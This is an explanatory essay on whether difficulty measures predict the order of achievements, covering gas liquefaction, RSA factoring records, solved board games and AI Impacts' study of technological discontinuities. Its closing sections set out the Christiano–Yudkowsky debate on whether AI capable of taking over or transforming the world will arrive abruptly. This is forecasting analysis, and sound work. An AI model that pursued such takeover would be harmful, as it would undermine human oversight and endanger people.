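The score is also not fully independent of history. If existing coolants were far too warm to liquefy a gas, it had to wait for a colder one, which was usually a gas that someone had already liquefied. Any field in which one solution supplies the tool for the next will tend to follow the expected order, so gases are close to a best case for the assumption.

### Fluorine and argon

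Fluorine's critical temperature is 18 degrees higher than nitrogen's, yet chemists liquefied it fourteen years later. For the first three of those years, nobody had isolated fluorine, because it combines with almost everything, including the vessels chemists tried to make it in. In an 1897 lecture, the French chemist Henri Moissan recalled that in earlier attempts Humphry Davy's gold and platinum vessels had corroded, acid vapours had killed Paulin Louyet, and George Gore's apparatus had exploded. Moissan isolated the gas in 1886 by passing a current through very dry, cold hydrofluoric acid, which he had made conductive with a potassium salt.

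Argon helps to separate the effect of late discovery from that of reactivity. Lord Rayleigh and Ramsay discovered it only in 1894, so, like fluorine, it was liquefied after nitrogen despite having a higher critical temperature. But argon is inert, and it was liquefied soon after its discovery. Ramsay sent Olszewski a flask of it in December 1894, and the results appeared early the next year. Fluorine, which is highly reactive, was liquefied eleven years after it was isolated.

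Fluorine's reactivity probably accounts for much of the difference. Olszewski's early method put gases under as much as 50 atmospheres in a glass tube, and even ordinary gases sometimes burst the glass. Moissan and Dewar instead cooled fluorine below its boiling point of −188 °C, where it condenses without compression, which required liquid oxygen rather than ethylene. Chemists knew before 1886 that fluorine was exceptionally reactive, so a measure of difficulty could have included its reactivity without using the dates of liquefaction. Argon, like nickel and cobalt, came late because nobody had known it existed.

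### What a forecaster could have predicted in 1850

In 1850 scientists had not settled whether every gas could be liquefied. John Dalton had said in 1801 that this could hardly be doubted, and the 1858 edition of William Whewell's history of science favors the same view. But Merz (1906) records that an earlier generation regarded oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen as permanent gases.

Andrews had not yet named the critical temperature, but a forecaster who had read Faraday would have known most of the idea. *Faraday to Jean-Baptiste-André Dumas 14 December 1844* describes a "disliquifying point" that appeared to be lower for lighter and more volatile gases. In the published paper, Faraday judged that even −110 °C was probably above this point for hydrogen, and perhaps for nitrogen and oxygen. He recorded this judgement of difficulty before the outcome was known, and it proved right, as hydrogen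 was the last of the three to be liquefied, by fifteen years.

Faraday also knew what to try next. He told Dumas that liquid nitrous oxide under an air pump might get colder than his existing bath by as much as the pump had already cooled that bath. That works out at about −143 °C, which would have been cold enough to liquefy oxygen. But a forecaster could not have inferred from this that stable liquid oxygen was 38 years away.

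The evidence available in 1850 suggested that hydrogen would be the last gas to be liquefied, but it gave little indication of the order of the others. Faraday had tried all six resistant gases at the same temperature and liquefied none of them, so these failures did not show which would be easier. By modern figures, nitric oxide should have liquefied under the 50 atmospheres he applied, so at least one failure was misleading, perhaps because the sample was impure.

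Faraday's remark about lighter gases suggests ranking them by density. Without coal gas, the order is oxygen, nitric oxide, nitrogen and carbon monoxide (equally dense), then hydrogen. This ranking gets seven of nine pairs right, but four of the seven involve hydrogen. A careful forecaster would have distrusted it, since his own tables show that ammonia, which is lighter than oxygen, liquefies at about 7 atmospheres on a mild day. It would later have failed for helium, which is twice as dense as hydrogen but has a critical temperature 28 degrees lower.

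## Factoring numbers and solving board games

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, as 7 and 13 give 91. If the number is the product of two primes of similar size, the work depends almost entirely on its length, so anyone can rank such numbers by difficulty before trying to factor them. Different metals and gases posed different problems, such as zinc's low boiling point or fluorine's reactivity, but a longer number needs only more of the same computation.

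RSA encryption, which dates from 1977, is secure only as long as nobody can recover two secret primes from their product. In March 1991 the American company RSA Laboratories published a list of such products as a public challenge. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the challenge was meant to encourage research into factoring. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, warns that the names of the numbers are confusing, because some numbers are named for how many decimal digits they have and others for how many binary digits (bits). RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, so it is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits, or 232 decimal digits.

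### How much work a number takes

Fast factoring methods find two squares that differ by a multiple of the number N. For 91, the squares of 10 and 3 work, because 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. Nobody can guess such squares for a large N, so a program first collects billions of relations, which are pairs of smaller numbers whose prime factors are all small. It then solves a huge system of equations to find a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times. Multiplying these relations together gives the two squares.

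*Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes the number field sieve as the fastest publicly known method for very long numbers, and record-setters were still using it in 2026. The running time of its general form grows roughly as

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and ln is the natural logarithm, so ln N is about 2.3 times the number of decimal digits in N. In trial division, which tests one possible factor after another, the exponent is proportional to the number of digits, and a 250-digit number could take almost 10¹²⁵ steps. In the number field sieve, the exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the number of digits. Adding ten digits multiplies the work by about five from RSA-100 to RSA-110, but by only about 2.6 from RSA-250 to RSA-260.

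The formula leaves out a correction that shrinks as N grows, so it is better for comparing how hard numbers are to factor than for predicting hours of computing. The comparisons are close for long numbers. A French and American team spent about 900 core-years (years of work by one processor core) on RSA-240 and 2,700 on RSA-250, three times as much, where the formula gives 2.7. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. The match is poorer for short numbers. Stamm-Wilbrandt reports in *RSA_numbers* that the same program, running on one desktop processor, took about an hour and a half to factor RSA-100 and nearly fourteen hours to factor RSA-110, nine times as long.

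The formula measures difficulty with known methods, and better methods can reduce that difficulty. In 1994 volunteers factored RSA-129 with an older method, the quadratic sieve, which took about 5,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that carries out a million instructions per second). Two years later another team factored RSA-130 with the number field sieve, and the main stage took an estimated 500 MIPS-years. Here the better method reduced the work but didn't change the ranking, because longer numbers take more work than shorter ones with either method.

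Mathematicians have not proved the formula even for the number field sieve. The exponent of one third depends on unproven assumptions, and the best guarantee that Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance could prove in 1992 has an exponent of one half. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a Google AI system had produced a claimed proof of a guarantee with an exponent of one third, which others still had to check. Nobody has shown that a much faster method is impossible. Rumours spread the same month that an AI company had found one, which would have made all the challenge numbers almost equally easy to factor. But Anthropic's eagerly awaited paper did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

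### The order of the RSA numbers

The table lists the 26 factored numbers from smallest to largest. RSA-129 comes from a 1977 magazine column and was not part of the 1991 challenge.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Largest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 330 | April 1991 | yes |
| RSA-110 | 364 | April 1992 | yes |
| RSA-120 | 397 | June 1993 | yes |
| RSA-129 | 426 | April 1994 | yes |
| RSA-130 | 430 | April 1996 | yes |
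| RSA-140 | 463 | February 1999 | yes |
| RSA-150 | 496 | 2004 | no |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | yes |
| RSA-160 | 530 | April 2003 | yes |
| RSA-170 | 563 | 29 December 2009 | no |
| RSA-576 | 576 | December 2003 | yes |
| RSA-180 | 596 | May 2010 | no |
| RSA-190 | 629 | November 2010 | no |
| RSA-640 | 640 | November 2005 | no |
| RSA-200 | 663 | May 2005 | yes |
| RSA-210 | 696 | September 2013 | no |
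| RSA-704 | 704 | July 2012 | no |
| RSA-220 | 729 | May 2016 | no |
| RSA-230 | 762 | August 2018 | no |
| RSA-232 | 768 | 17 February 2020 | no |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 12 December 2009 | yes |
| RSA-240 | 795 | November 2019 | yes |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 28 February 2020 | yes |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | yes |
| RSA-270 | 895 | 12 November 2026 | no |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | yes |

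The smaller number was factored first in 303 of the 325 pairs, a pairwise hit rate of 0.93 (Kendall's tau is 0.86). Another 28 numbers on the list have not yet been factored, and all of them are larger than any in the table. Including them raises the hit rate to 0.98.

The order of the fifteen records is no evidence for the assumption, because each record has to be larger than the last. But nobody skipped far ahead, which is better evidence. By the formula, no record took more than about thirty times as much work as the one before it. RSA-2048, the longest number on the list, would take more than 200 billion times as much work as RSA-250.

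Eight of the 22 reversals involve RSA-768. A team of thirteen people spent two years factoring it, using the equivalent of almost 2,000 years of computing on one processor core. Five months after they finished, two people at Moscow State University factored RSA-180 on three ordinary PCs. By the formula, RSA-768 is about 280 times as hard, so the first team could certainly have factored RSA-180, but had little reason to. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, says researchers need regular records to update their recommended lengths for encryption keys. Factoring a number well below the record doesn't help them do that.

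Prizes also influenced the choice of target. RSA Laboratories offered $10,000 for RSA-576, and a team won it in 2003, six years before anyone factored the smaller RSA-170. The company had withdrawn RSA-150 from the challenge, and a team factored it only after others had factored three larger numbers. But teams did not always factor the prize numbers first. The team that won $20,000 for RSA-640 had factored the larger RSA-200, a record, six months earlier.

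A number can also stay unfactored because nobody attempts it. More than six years passed between the factoring of RSA-250 and RSA-260, although the second needed only about three times as much work and Thomé called it "certainly feasible". Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored it with about 4,900 GPU-days of computing, worth some $414,000. (GPUs are chips that do many calculations in parallel.) Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he used the number field sieve and no new algorithm. AI coding agents helped him adapt existing software to GPUs, which he estimated cut the cost of the main stage about tenfold. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with similar help. RSA-270, which is very slightly easier, was not factored until eight weeks after that.

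Once the record stood at 768 bits, a forecaster could safely say that people were able to factor RSA-180, but could not have used the formula to predict when somebody would bother to do it.

### Measuring the difficulty of a board game

Board games have no single measure of difficulty as good as the length of a number is for factoring. State-space complexity is the number of positions that players can reach from the start of a game. Game-tree complexity is the number of lines of play that a full search from the start would have to follow. A common estimate of game-tree complexity is the average number of legal moves per turn raised to the power of the number of moves in a game. Othello games last about 60 moves, with about ten choices at each, which gives 10⁶⁰, close to the usual figure of 10⁵⁸. The number of positions is only 10²⁸, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position.

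Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, takes three grades of "solved" from the 1994 thesis of the computer scientist Victor Allis. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved who wins with perfect play, even without knowing how. In Hex, for example, a short argument shows that the first player can always win, but nobody knows the winning moves on a large board. A game is weakly solved if someone has a strategy that secures the best result from the starting position, and strongly solved if someone has such a strategy for every legal position. The dates below are for each game's first weak or strong solution.

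The table ranks nine games by the number of positions. The complexities are rounded standard estimates.

| Game | Positions | Game-tree complexity | Solved | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 1993 | draw |
| Awari (an African sowing game) | 10¹² | 10³² | 2002 | draw |
| Connect Four | 10¹³ | 10²¹ | 1988 | first player wins |
| Checkers | 10²⁰ | 10³¹ | 2007 | draw |
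| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | 2023 (claimed) | draw |
| Qubic (4×4×4 tic-tac-toe) | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 1980 | first player wins |
| Chess | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹²³ | open | unknown |
| Go-moku (five in a row, 15×15) | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 1993–94 | first player wins |
| Go (19×19) | 10¹⁷⁰ | 10³⁶⁰ | open | unknown |

Nine men's morris and go-moku were solved too close together to order, and chess and Go are both unsolved, which leaves 34 pairs of games to compare. Ranking by number of positions gets 23 of them right, a hit rate of 0.68, and ranking by game-tree complexity gets 25, or 0.74. Most of the correct pairs include chess or Go, which are large by either measure. Among the seven solved games, ranking by positions gets 10 of 20 pairs right and ranking by game-tree complexity gets 11, about what guessing would get.

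The 2023 date for Othello is provisional unless an independent team confirms the result. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. He gives one optimal game and claims that if either player departs from it at any point, his software can take the other side and at least draw. That would be a weak solution. Confirming it is much harder than confirming the factors of RSA-260, which anyone can do by division, because it means repeating or auditing the enormous search that ruled out a win for either player. Counting Othello as open would hardly change the scores, to 0.66 and 0.72.

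### Why go-moku came before checkers

Go-moku has about 10⁸⁵ times as many positions as checkers, yet Allis solved it more than a decade earlier. Its game tree is also larger, so neither measure explains why it was solved first.

A solver can prove that the first player wins without examining the whole tree. It needs to find only one good move for that player at each turn, provided the move works against every possible reply. If each player has b choices per turn and a game lasts d moves, the proof covers about b^(d/2) lines instead of b^d. In go-moku, a player has about 210 choices at each turn and a typical game lasts some 30 moves, so the proof would need about 210¹⁵, or 10³⁵, lines, which is still far too many to check.

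But most of those replies lose at once. A player who has four stones in a row with an open end will complete five on the next turn unless the opponent blocks. Three in a row with both ends open leaves the opponent only a few useful replies. If the first player makes a threat at every turn and the opponent has three replies to each instead of 210, the number of lines of play falls to 3¹⁵, about 14 million.

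Allis's program reduced the work further by letting the defender make all the blocking replies to a threat at once. An attack that beat this impossible defence would also beat any single reply, so the program did not need to try the replies separately. Oren Patashnik had used forced moves in a similar way when he solved Qubic in 1980. He chose the difficult moves himself and left the sequences of threats to the computer.

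Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so to solve it, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had to prove that neither player could force a win. They started in 1989 and ran dozens of computers on the problem almost continuously until 2007. The team worked backwards from finished games to build a database of the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the database.

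For games solved this way, the number of positions matters more than the number of lines of play, because the computer can store the result of each position and reuse it. Nine men's morris has a larger game tree than checkers, but its roughly ten billion positions were few enough for Ralph Gasser to solve it in 1993. In 2002, John Romein and Henri Bal calculated the result of every position in awari, according to the University of Alberta's *Solved Games*.

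The survey by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that decision complexity, roughly how hard it is to find the right moves, matters more than state-space complexity. Lecture notes by Hsu (2013), *Games solved*, list two further conclusions from the survey: there is a trade-off between knowledge-based and brute-force methods, and the effort needed to solve a game is clearly related to the first player's initiative. A later paper, *solving games*, also explains solvability partly by which techniques suit a game.

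The dates fit these conclusions. All three games that the first player wins were solved by 1994. The four draws were solved in order from fewest positions to most: nine men's morris, awari, checkers and Othello. That is encouraging, but a random order of four games would match one time in 24, and nobody knew for certain which games were draws until they were solved. A forecaster could have reasonably guessed that the first player wins go-moku, because players already knew that moving first was a large advantage and had invented rules to limit it.

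### What experts forecast

In 1990 Allis and two colleagues forecast how strong the best program for each game would be in 2000. They published the forecast in 1991, before Allis's thesis. Hsu (2015) lists their categories in a later version of the lecture, and these run from amateur strength to a complete solution. Connect Four and Qubic were already solved when they wrote, so eight forecasts remain for the games considered here, counting Go on the small 9×9 board separately.

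| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | solved | right (1993) |
| Go-moku | solved | right (1993–94) |
| Awari | solved | wrong (2002) |
| Checkers | better than the champion | right |
| Othello | better than the champion | right |
| Chess | as good as the champion | right |
| Go (9×9) | grandmaster | wrong, programs were much weaker |
| Go (19×19) | amateur | right |

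Six of the eight predictions were right, and the other two were too optimistic. The forecast did even better on the order in which games would be solved. Awari was solved two years late, but still before checkers and Othello, and chess and Go remain unsolved. Pairing each of the three games that the forecasters expected to see solved with each of these four gives 12 pairs, all in the order they expected. Ranking games by number of positions gets 9 of the 12 right, and ranking them by game-tree complexity gets 8.

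Experts beat both measures mainly because they expected go-moku to be solved early despite its size, since they knew that threats made the search manageable. But Allis then solved go-moku himself, so part of this success came from forecasters predicting work they could do themselves. Outsiders would not have that advantage, and neither would experts forecasting AI tasks that nobody knows how to approach.

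Van den Herik and colleagues expected three more games to be solved by 2010: awari, checkers and Othello. Awari was solved the year their survey appeared, so that prediction was hardly a test. Checkers was solved in 2007, three years before the deadline, but the claimed solution of Othello came thirteen years after it. They also correctly expected 19×19 Go programs to be no better than amateurs in 2010. The order they predicted was correct again, since Othello followed the other two and neither chess nor Go has been solved. This time, though, simply ranking the games by number of positions would have given the same order.

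### Beating the champion

A program can beat the best human player without solving the game, because it only has to choose better moves than its opponent. The strongest conventional Othello programs were consistently beating people while the game was still unsolved. *OLIVAW* (2021), which describes an Othello program that taught itself to play, explains that these conventional programs take their opening moves from large databases, search hundreds of millions of positions per move in the middle of the game, and play perfectly once 20 to 30 moves remain.

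For four of the games, the two kinds of success came in these years:

| Game | Program beat or replaced the champion | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 (Chinook) | 2007 |
| Chess | May 1997 (Deep Blue) | open |
| Othello | August 1997 (Logistello) | 2023 (claimed) |
| Go (19×19) | 2016 (AlphaGo) | open |

Both complexity measures rank these games, from least to most complex, as checkers, Othello, chess and Go. Five of the six pairs in the champion column agree with that ranking, a hit rate of 0.83, as do all five pairs that can be scored in the solution column.

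The one reversal, chess before Othello, involves a gap of only three months and probably reflects when people arranged matches. In 1980 the program The Moor had already won one game of six against the reigning Othello world champion, Hiroshi Inoue. Chess attracted far more money and attention, and IBM built special hardware for Deep Blue. The date for checkers is also less clear-cut. The champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from the 1994 match after six draws because he was ill, so Chinook took the title without winning a game. The following year it won a match against another leading player, Don Lafferty, still well before programs won at the other three games.

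Go took nineteen years longer than chess, only partly because it is a larger game. Chess programmers could write rules that judged a position fairly well by counting pieces and adjusting for things such as the safety of the king. Nobody managed to write good enough rules for Go. AlphaGo used neural networks that learned to judge positions from human games and from games it played against itself. Ranking the games by complexity gives the correct order, with Go after chess, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by searching only a tiny fraction of Go's 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

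## Flight, nuclear weapons and other inventions: whether weaker versions come first

Chess and Go are different problems, and a program that wins at one may be useless at the other. Some forecasters rely on a narrower claim about a single technology, that someone builds a slightly weaker version before anyone builds a powerful one. If this is true of dangerous technologies, people will encounter a less dangerous version first and have some time to prepare.

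The claim that slightly weaker versions of an invention come first is almost trivial if any forerunner counts, because every invention has forerunners. The claim is more informative if "slightly weaker" refers to performance, such as a bomb half as powerful or a plane that flies half as far. AI Impacts tested something close to this by looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. When a performance record rises many times over in one step, nobody had built anything in between, at least by that measure.

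### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress:

size = (new value − old value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the old value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a trend grows by a constant percentage, the calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and classed those of at least a hundred as large. It called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

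The number of years of progress that the atomic bomb represented depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. An atomic bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. That jump would equal three million years of progress if explosives had been gaining the same amount of power every year, but fewer than 6,000 if their power had been doubling every 500 years. AI Impacts (2015) estimates about 7,000 years.

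According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the 38 trends in the full study contained 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Many appeared in short or noisy trends, where a surprising value means little. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten events that produced large and robust ones. The last column of the table gives the nearest earlier version of the same technology, and is based on general history, not the study.

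| Event | Year | What jumped | Size (years) | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 100 | low, flat-topped tombs |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | size of ship | about 400 | smaller iron steamships |
| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | shorter undersea cables |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | the cable of 1858 |
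| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 | guns with a shorter range |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 | planes with a shorter range |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 | shorter suspension bridges |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | none |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | rockets with a shorter range |
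| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | a related ceramic, 1986 |

Nine of the ten had an earlier, weaker version, but sometimes it was much weaker. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 metres tall, while the previous record was about 13 metres.

Five more events produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. They were the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets that a rocket shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

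### Where the jumps occurred

Discontinuities were most common in trends for what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities of a product that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

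Size can jump without anyone solving a hard problem. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern because he wanted an enormous ship, and it lost money for years. Such jumps reflect effort more than difficulty, so they are weak evidence against the claim that weaker versions come first. The Paris Gun may be similar. Grace suggests that an army could have built one earlier, but had little use for a gun too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

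Progress often sped up after a discontinuity. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check.

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of 38. A reply to *a prior for technological discontinuities* explains that researchers had already dropped weaker candidates before the final test. That proportion, about a third, is best read as a loose upper limit on the share of all technologies with such discontinuities.

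### Crossing the Atlantic

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified Vickers Vimy bomber. The flight took about 16 hours and ended in a crash landing. Their average speed, 106 knots, was about four times that of the fastest ocean liner, the previous record holder.

In 1919 a plane could for the first time fly far enough for its speed to count, but aircraft had not suddenly become faster. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years in the airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956.

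The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years planes gained speed and range, but the extra speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles of the shortest crossing, so the gains in speed all showed up in the record at once.

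A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, another crew made a weaker version of the crossing, flying it in several hops over more than ten days. Their longest hop covered more than half the ocean. A forecaster could have anticipated a non-stop crossing by plotting the range of aircraft, but not by plotting only Atlantic crossing times, which all came from ships before these flights.

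The intercontinental missile repeated this pattern, and physics determines the size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a certain launch speed to reach a given distance. Over flat ground and without air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is v/√2 = √(gR/2), which is about 6,900 knots for a range of 1,600 miles.

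Before missiles, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic had to travel more than twenty times as fast, however gradually rockets had improved over shorter distances. Grace points out that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could have predicted the jump.

### The first nuclear weapons

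Nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon, even a weak one, before 1945. The test in New Mexico that July was a full-scale trial of the design used in the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August.

Grace lists several features that might explain the jump. The energy came from splitting atomic nuclei, which store far more of it than chemical bonds do. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists learned that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth attempting on a huge scale. Finally, a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material.

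A half-size bomb is not half as powerful, mainly because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which may split others. If each split causes k more on average, the number after n generations is kⁿ times the number at the start. If a million nuclei split at the start, about 45 split in the ten-thousandth generation when k is 0.999, and about 22 billion when k is 1.001. In a lump of uranium smaller than the critical mass, so many neutrons escape through the surface that k stays below one and the reaction dies out.

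Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the change at k = 1 from the jump in explosive power. The jump was between two technologies, chemical and nuclear explosives, while the change at k = 1 happens within one device, as someone adds fuel to a nuclear pile (an early reactor) that has so far done almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could become powerful abruptly, had the pile in mind when he compared AI with nuclear technology. In a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace says that an abrupt change during training matters only if the finished system is much better than the one before it.

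### Poor first versions

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the same study, looked for regularities in inventions that gave people a new ability. He left out most record-breaking ships and buildings because they mainly required someone with the money and the desire to build them. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), he describes four patterns and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

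The first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, which is the pattern closest to the claim that weaker versions come first. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors giving up everything else to reach a milestone. For example, a team that needs a bomber to fly across an ocean will sacrifice the plane's ability to carry bombs.

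Korzekwa also observes that progress tends to speed up after a major advance. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser appeared in 1960. Computer hardware is an exception, because it has improved at a steady rate through several changes of technology.

His third pattern is that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before famous ones. This gives only limited support to the claim that weaker versions come first, because the earlier advance often belongs to a different technology. Before the laser, for example, the Manhattan Project produced very bright flashes by setting off explosives in argon gas, but an argon flash is not a weak laser, and nobody could have learned how to build a laser by studying one.

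Finally, experts keep disagreeing about what will work until somebody succeeds. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail completely, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work. So even if a weaker version comes first, experts may not agree on what stronger version will follow, or how soon.

Korzekwa regards the bomb as the clearest exception to the pattern of poor first versions. He thinks that with more time, uranium and plutonium, its designers would probably have first built a device that was useless as a weapon. A reader disagreed, arguing that making the material was the hardest part of the project and that the critical mass rules out a weak bomb. Korzekwa answered that the useless device would have been bigger and heavier, not less powerful. An early plutonium design, for example, would have been too long to fit in an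 aircraft. The reader replied that the Hiroshima bomb was already crude and inefficient, yet far more powerful than any conventional bomb, which Korzekwa accepted as a fair point. The critical mass better explains why nobody built a weak bomb, though the shortage of time and material may explain why nobody built one too heavy to drop.

### Choosing the measure

The same reader objected more generally that for any invention, someone can find a measure and a period over which progress looks smooth, so the claim that progress is smooth can never turn out false. The history of the steam engine could begin with the steam-powered devices of antiquity or with Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine of 1712. Starting with the ancient devices makes the engine's development appear to have taken many centuries longer.

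AI Impacts' results depend heavily on the choice of measure and past trend. The Atlantic cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a message of 140 characters, that was more than two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a message of over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating toward a limit in the late 1860s, as the data for British warships suggest. Land speed records show no discontinuities of more than ten years when treated as one trend, but four such discontinuities when split into several trends.

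This objection weakens Korzekwa's patterns more than it weakens the study. AI Impacts set a ten-year threshold and applied it to every trend, so a trend could fail the test, and 20 of the 38 did. Korzekwa selected examples from technologies he knew and did not count how often each pattern held. He said he was describing what usually happens rather than proposing a law.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on weaker AI

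The dispute over whether AI will advance gradually is older than the study. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, stated the gradual view more precisely in 2018.

Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so a slightly less capable AI will come before an extremely capable one. He also argues that the less capable AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He therefore expects the world economy to double within some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. He thinks history strongly supports this argument, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

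He also has an economic reason for expecting weaker versions first. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a huge investment, then one that could only transform it would have been worth half as much six months earlier, and somebody would have built it. The same reasoning explains why the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business, could invent the aeroplane. Their first plane was worth very little, so few people were competing to build one. By the time planes mattered to the economy, a large industry was improving them step by step.

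In a 2021 reply, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems will resemble the powerful one, but rejects the idea that a similar design implies a similar effect. A system built on 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not do 95% as much. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful plane were not planes that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was nearly self-sustaining but produced almost nothing.

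Yudkowsky's main example is biological. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing close to a tenth of our effect on the environment. Christiano had already answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their usefulness or their ability to do science, whereas AI developers will try to make every version as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, and AI developers might come across a change like that too.

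Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about the history of flight than it appears, because Yudkowsky is talking about achieving powered, controlled flight and Christiano about changing how people travel. The Wrights did cross a threshold when they first flew, but their 1903 plane was a weak version of the planes that changed travel, which took decades to develop. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* suggests that the two actually disagree about whether early progress in very general AI will come from existing systems improving along their present curves or from new systems on steeper ones. The Atlantic record shows that a new system on a steeper curve can cause a jump even when its own progress is gradual.

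### What the trends can decide

On balance, the 38 trends support Christiano's view. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, and still found few jumps in measures of how well a product does its job. It found none in the three trends that came closest to measuring net value, although Grace warns that these were hard to measure and could contain jumps that the study missed. The study also found no jump of more than ten years in its two AI trends, which were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at labelling images around the time of AlexNet, an influential neural network of 2012.

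But the trends cannot show whether AI has a threshold like a critical mass. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that most technologies jump, so finding many that did not is only weak evidence against him. Someone in 1935 who studied the history of gunpowder and TNT would have learned nothing about fission. Christiano's prediction is about the whole economy, and none of the trends measures a technology's effect on that.

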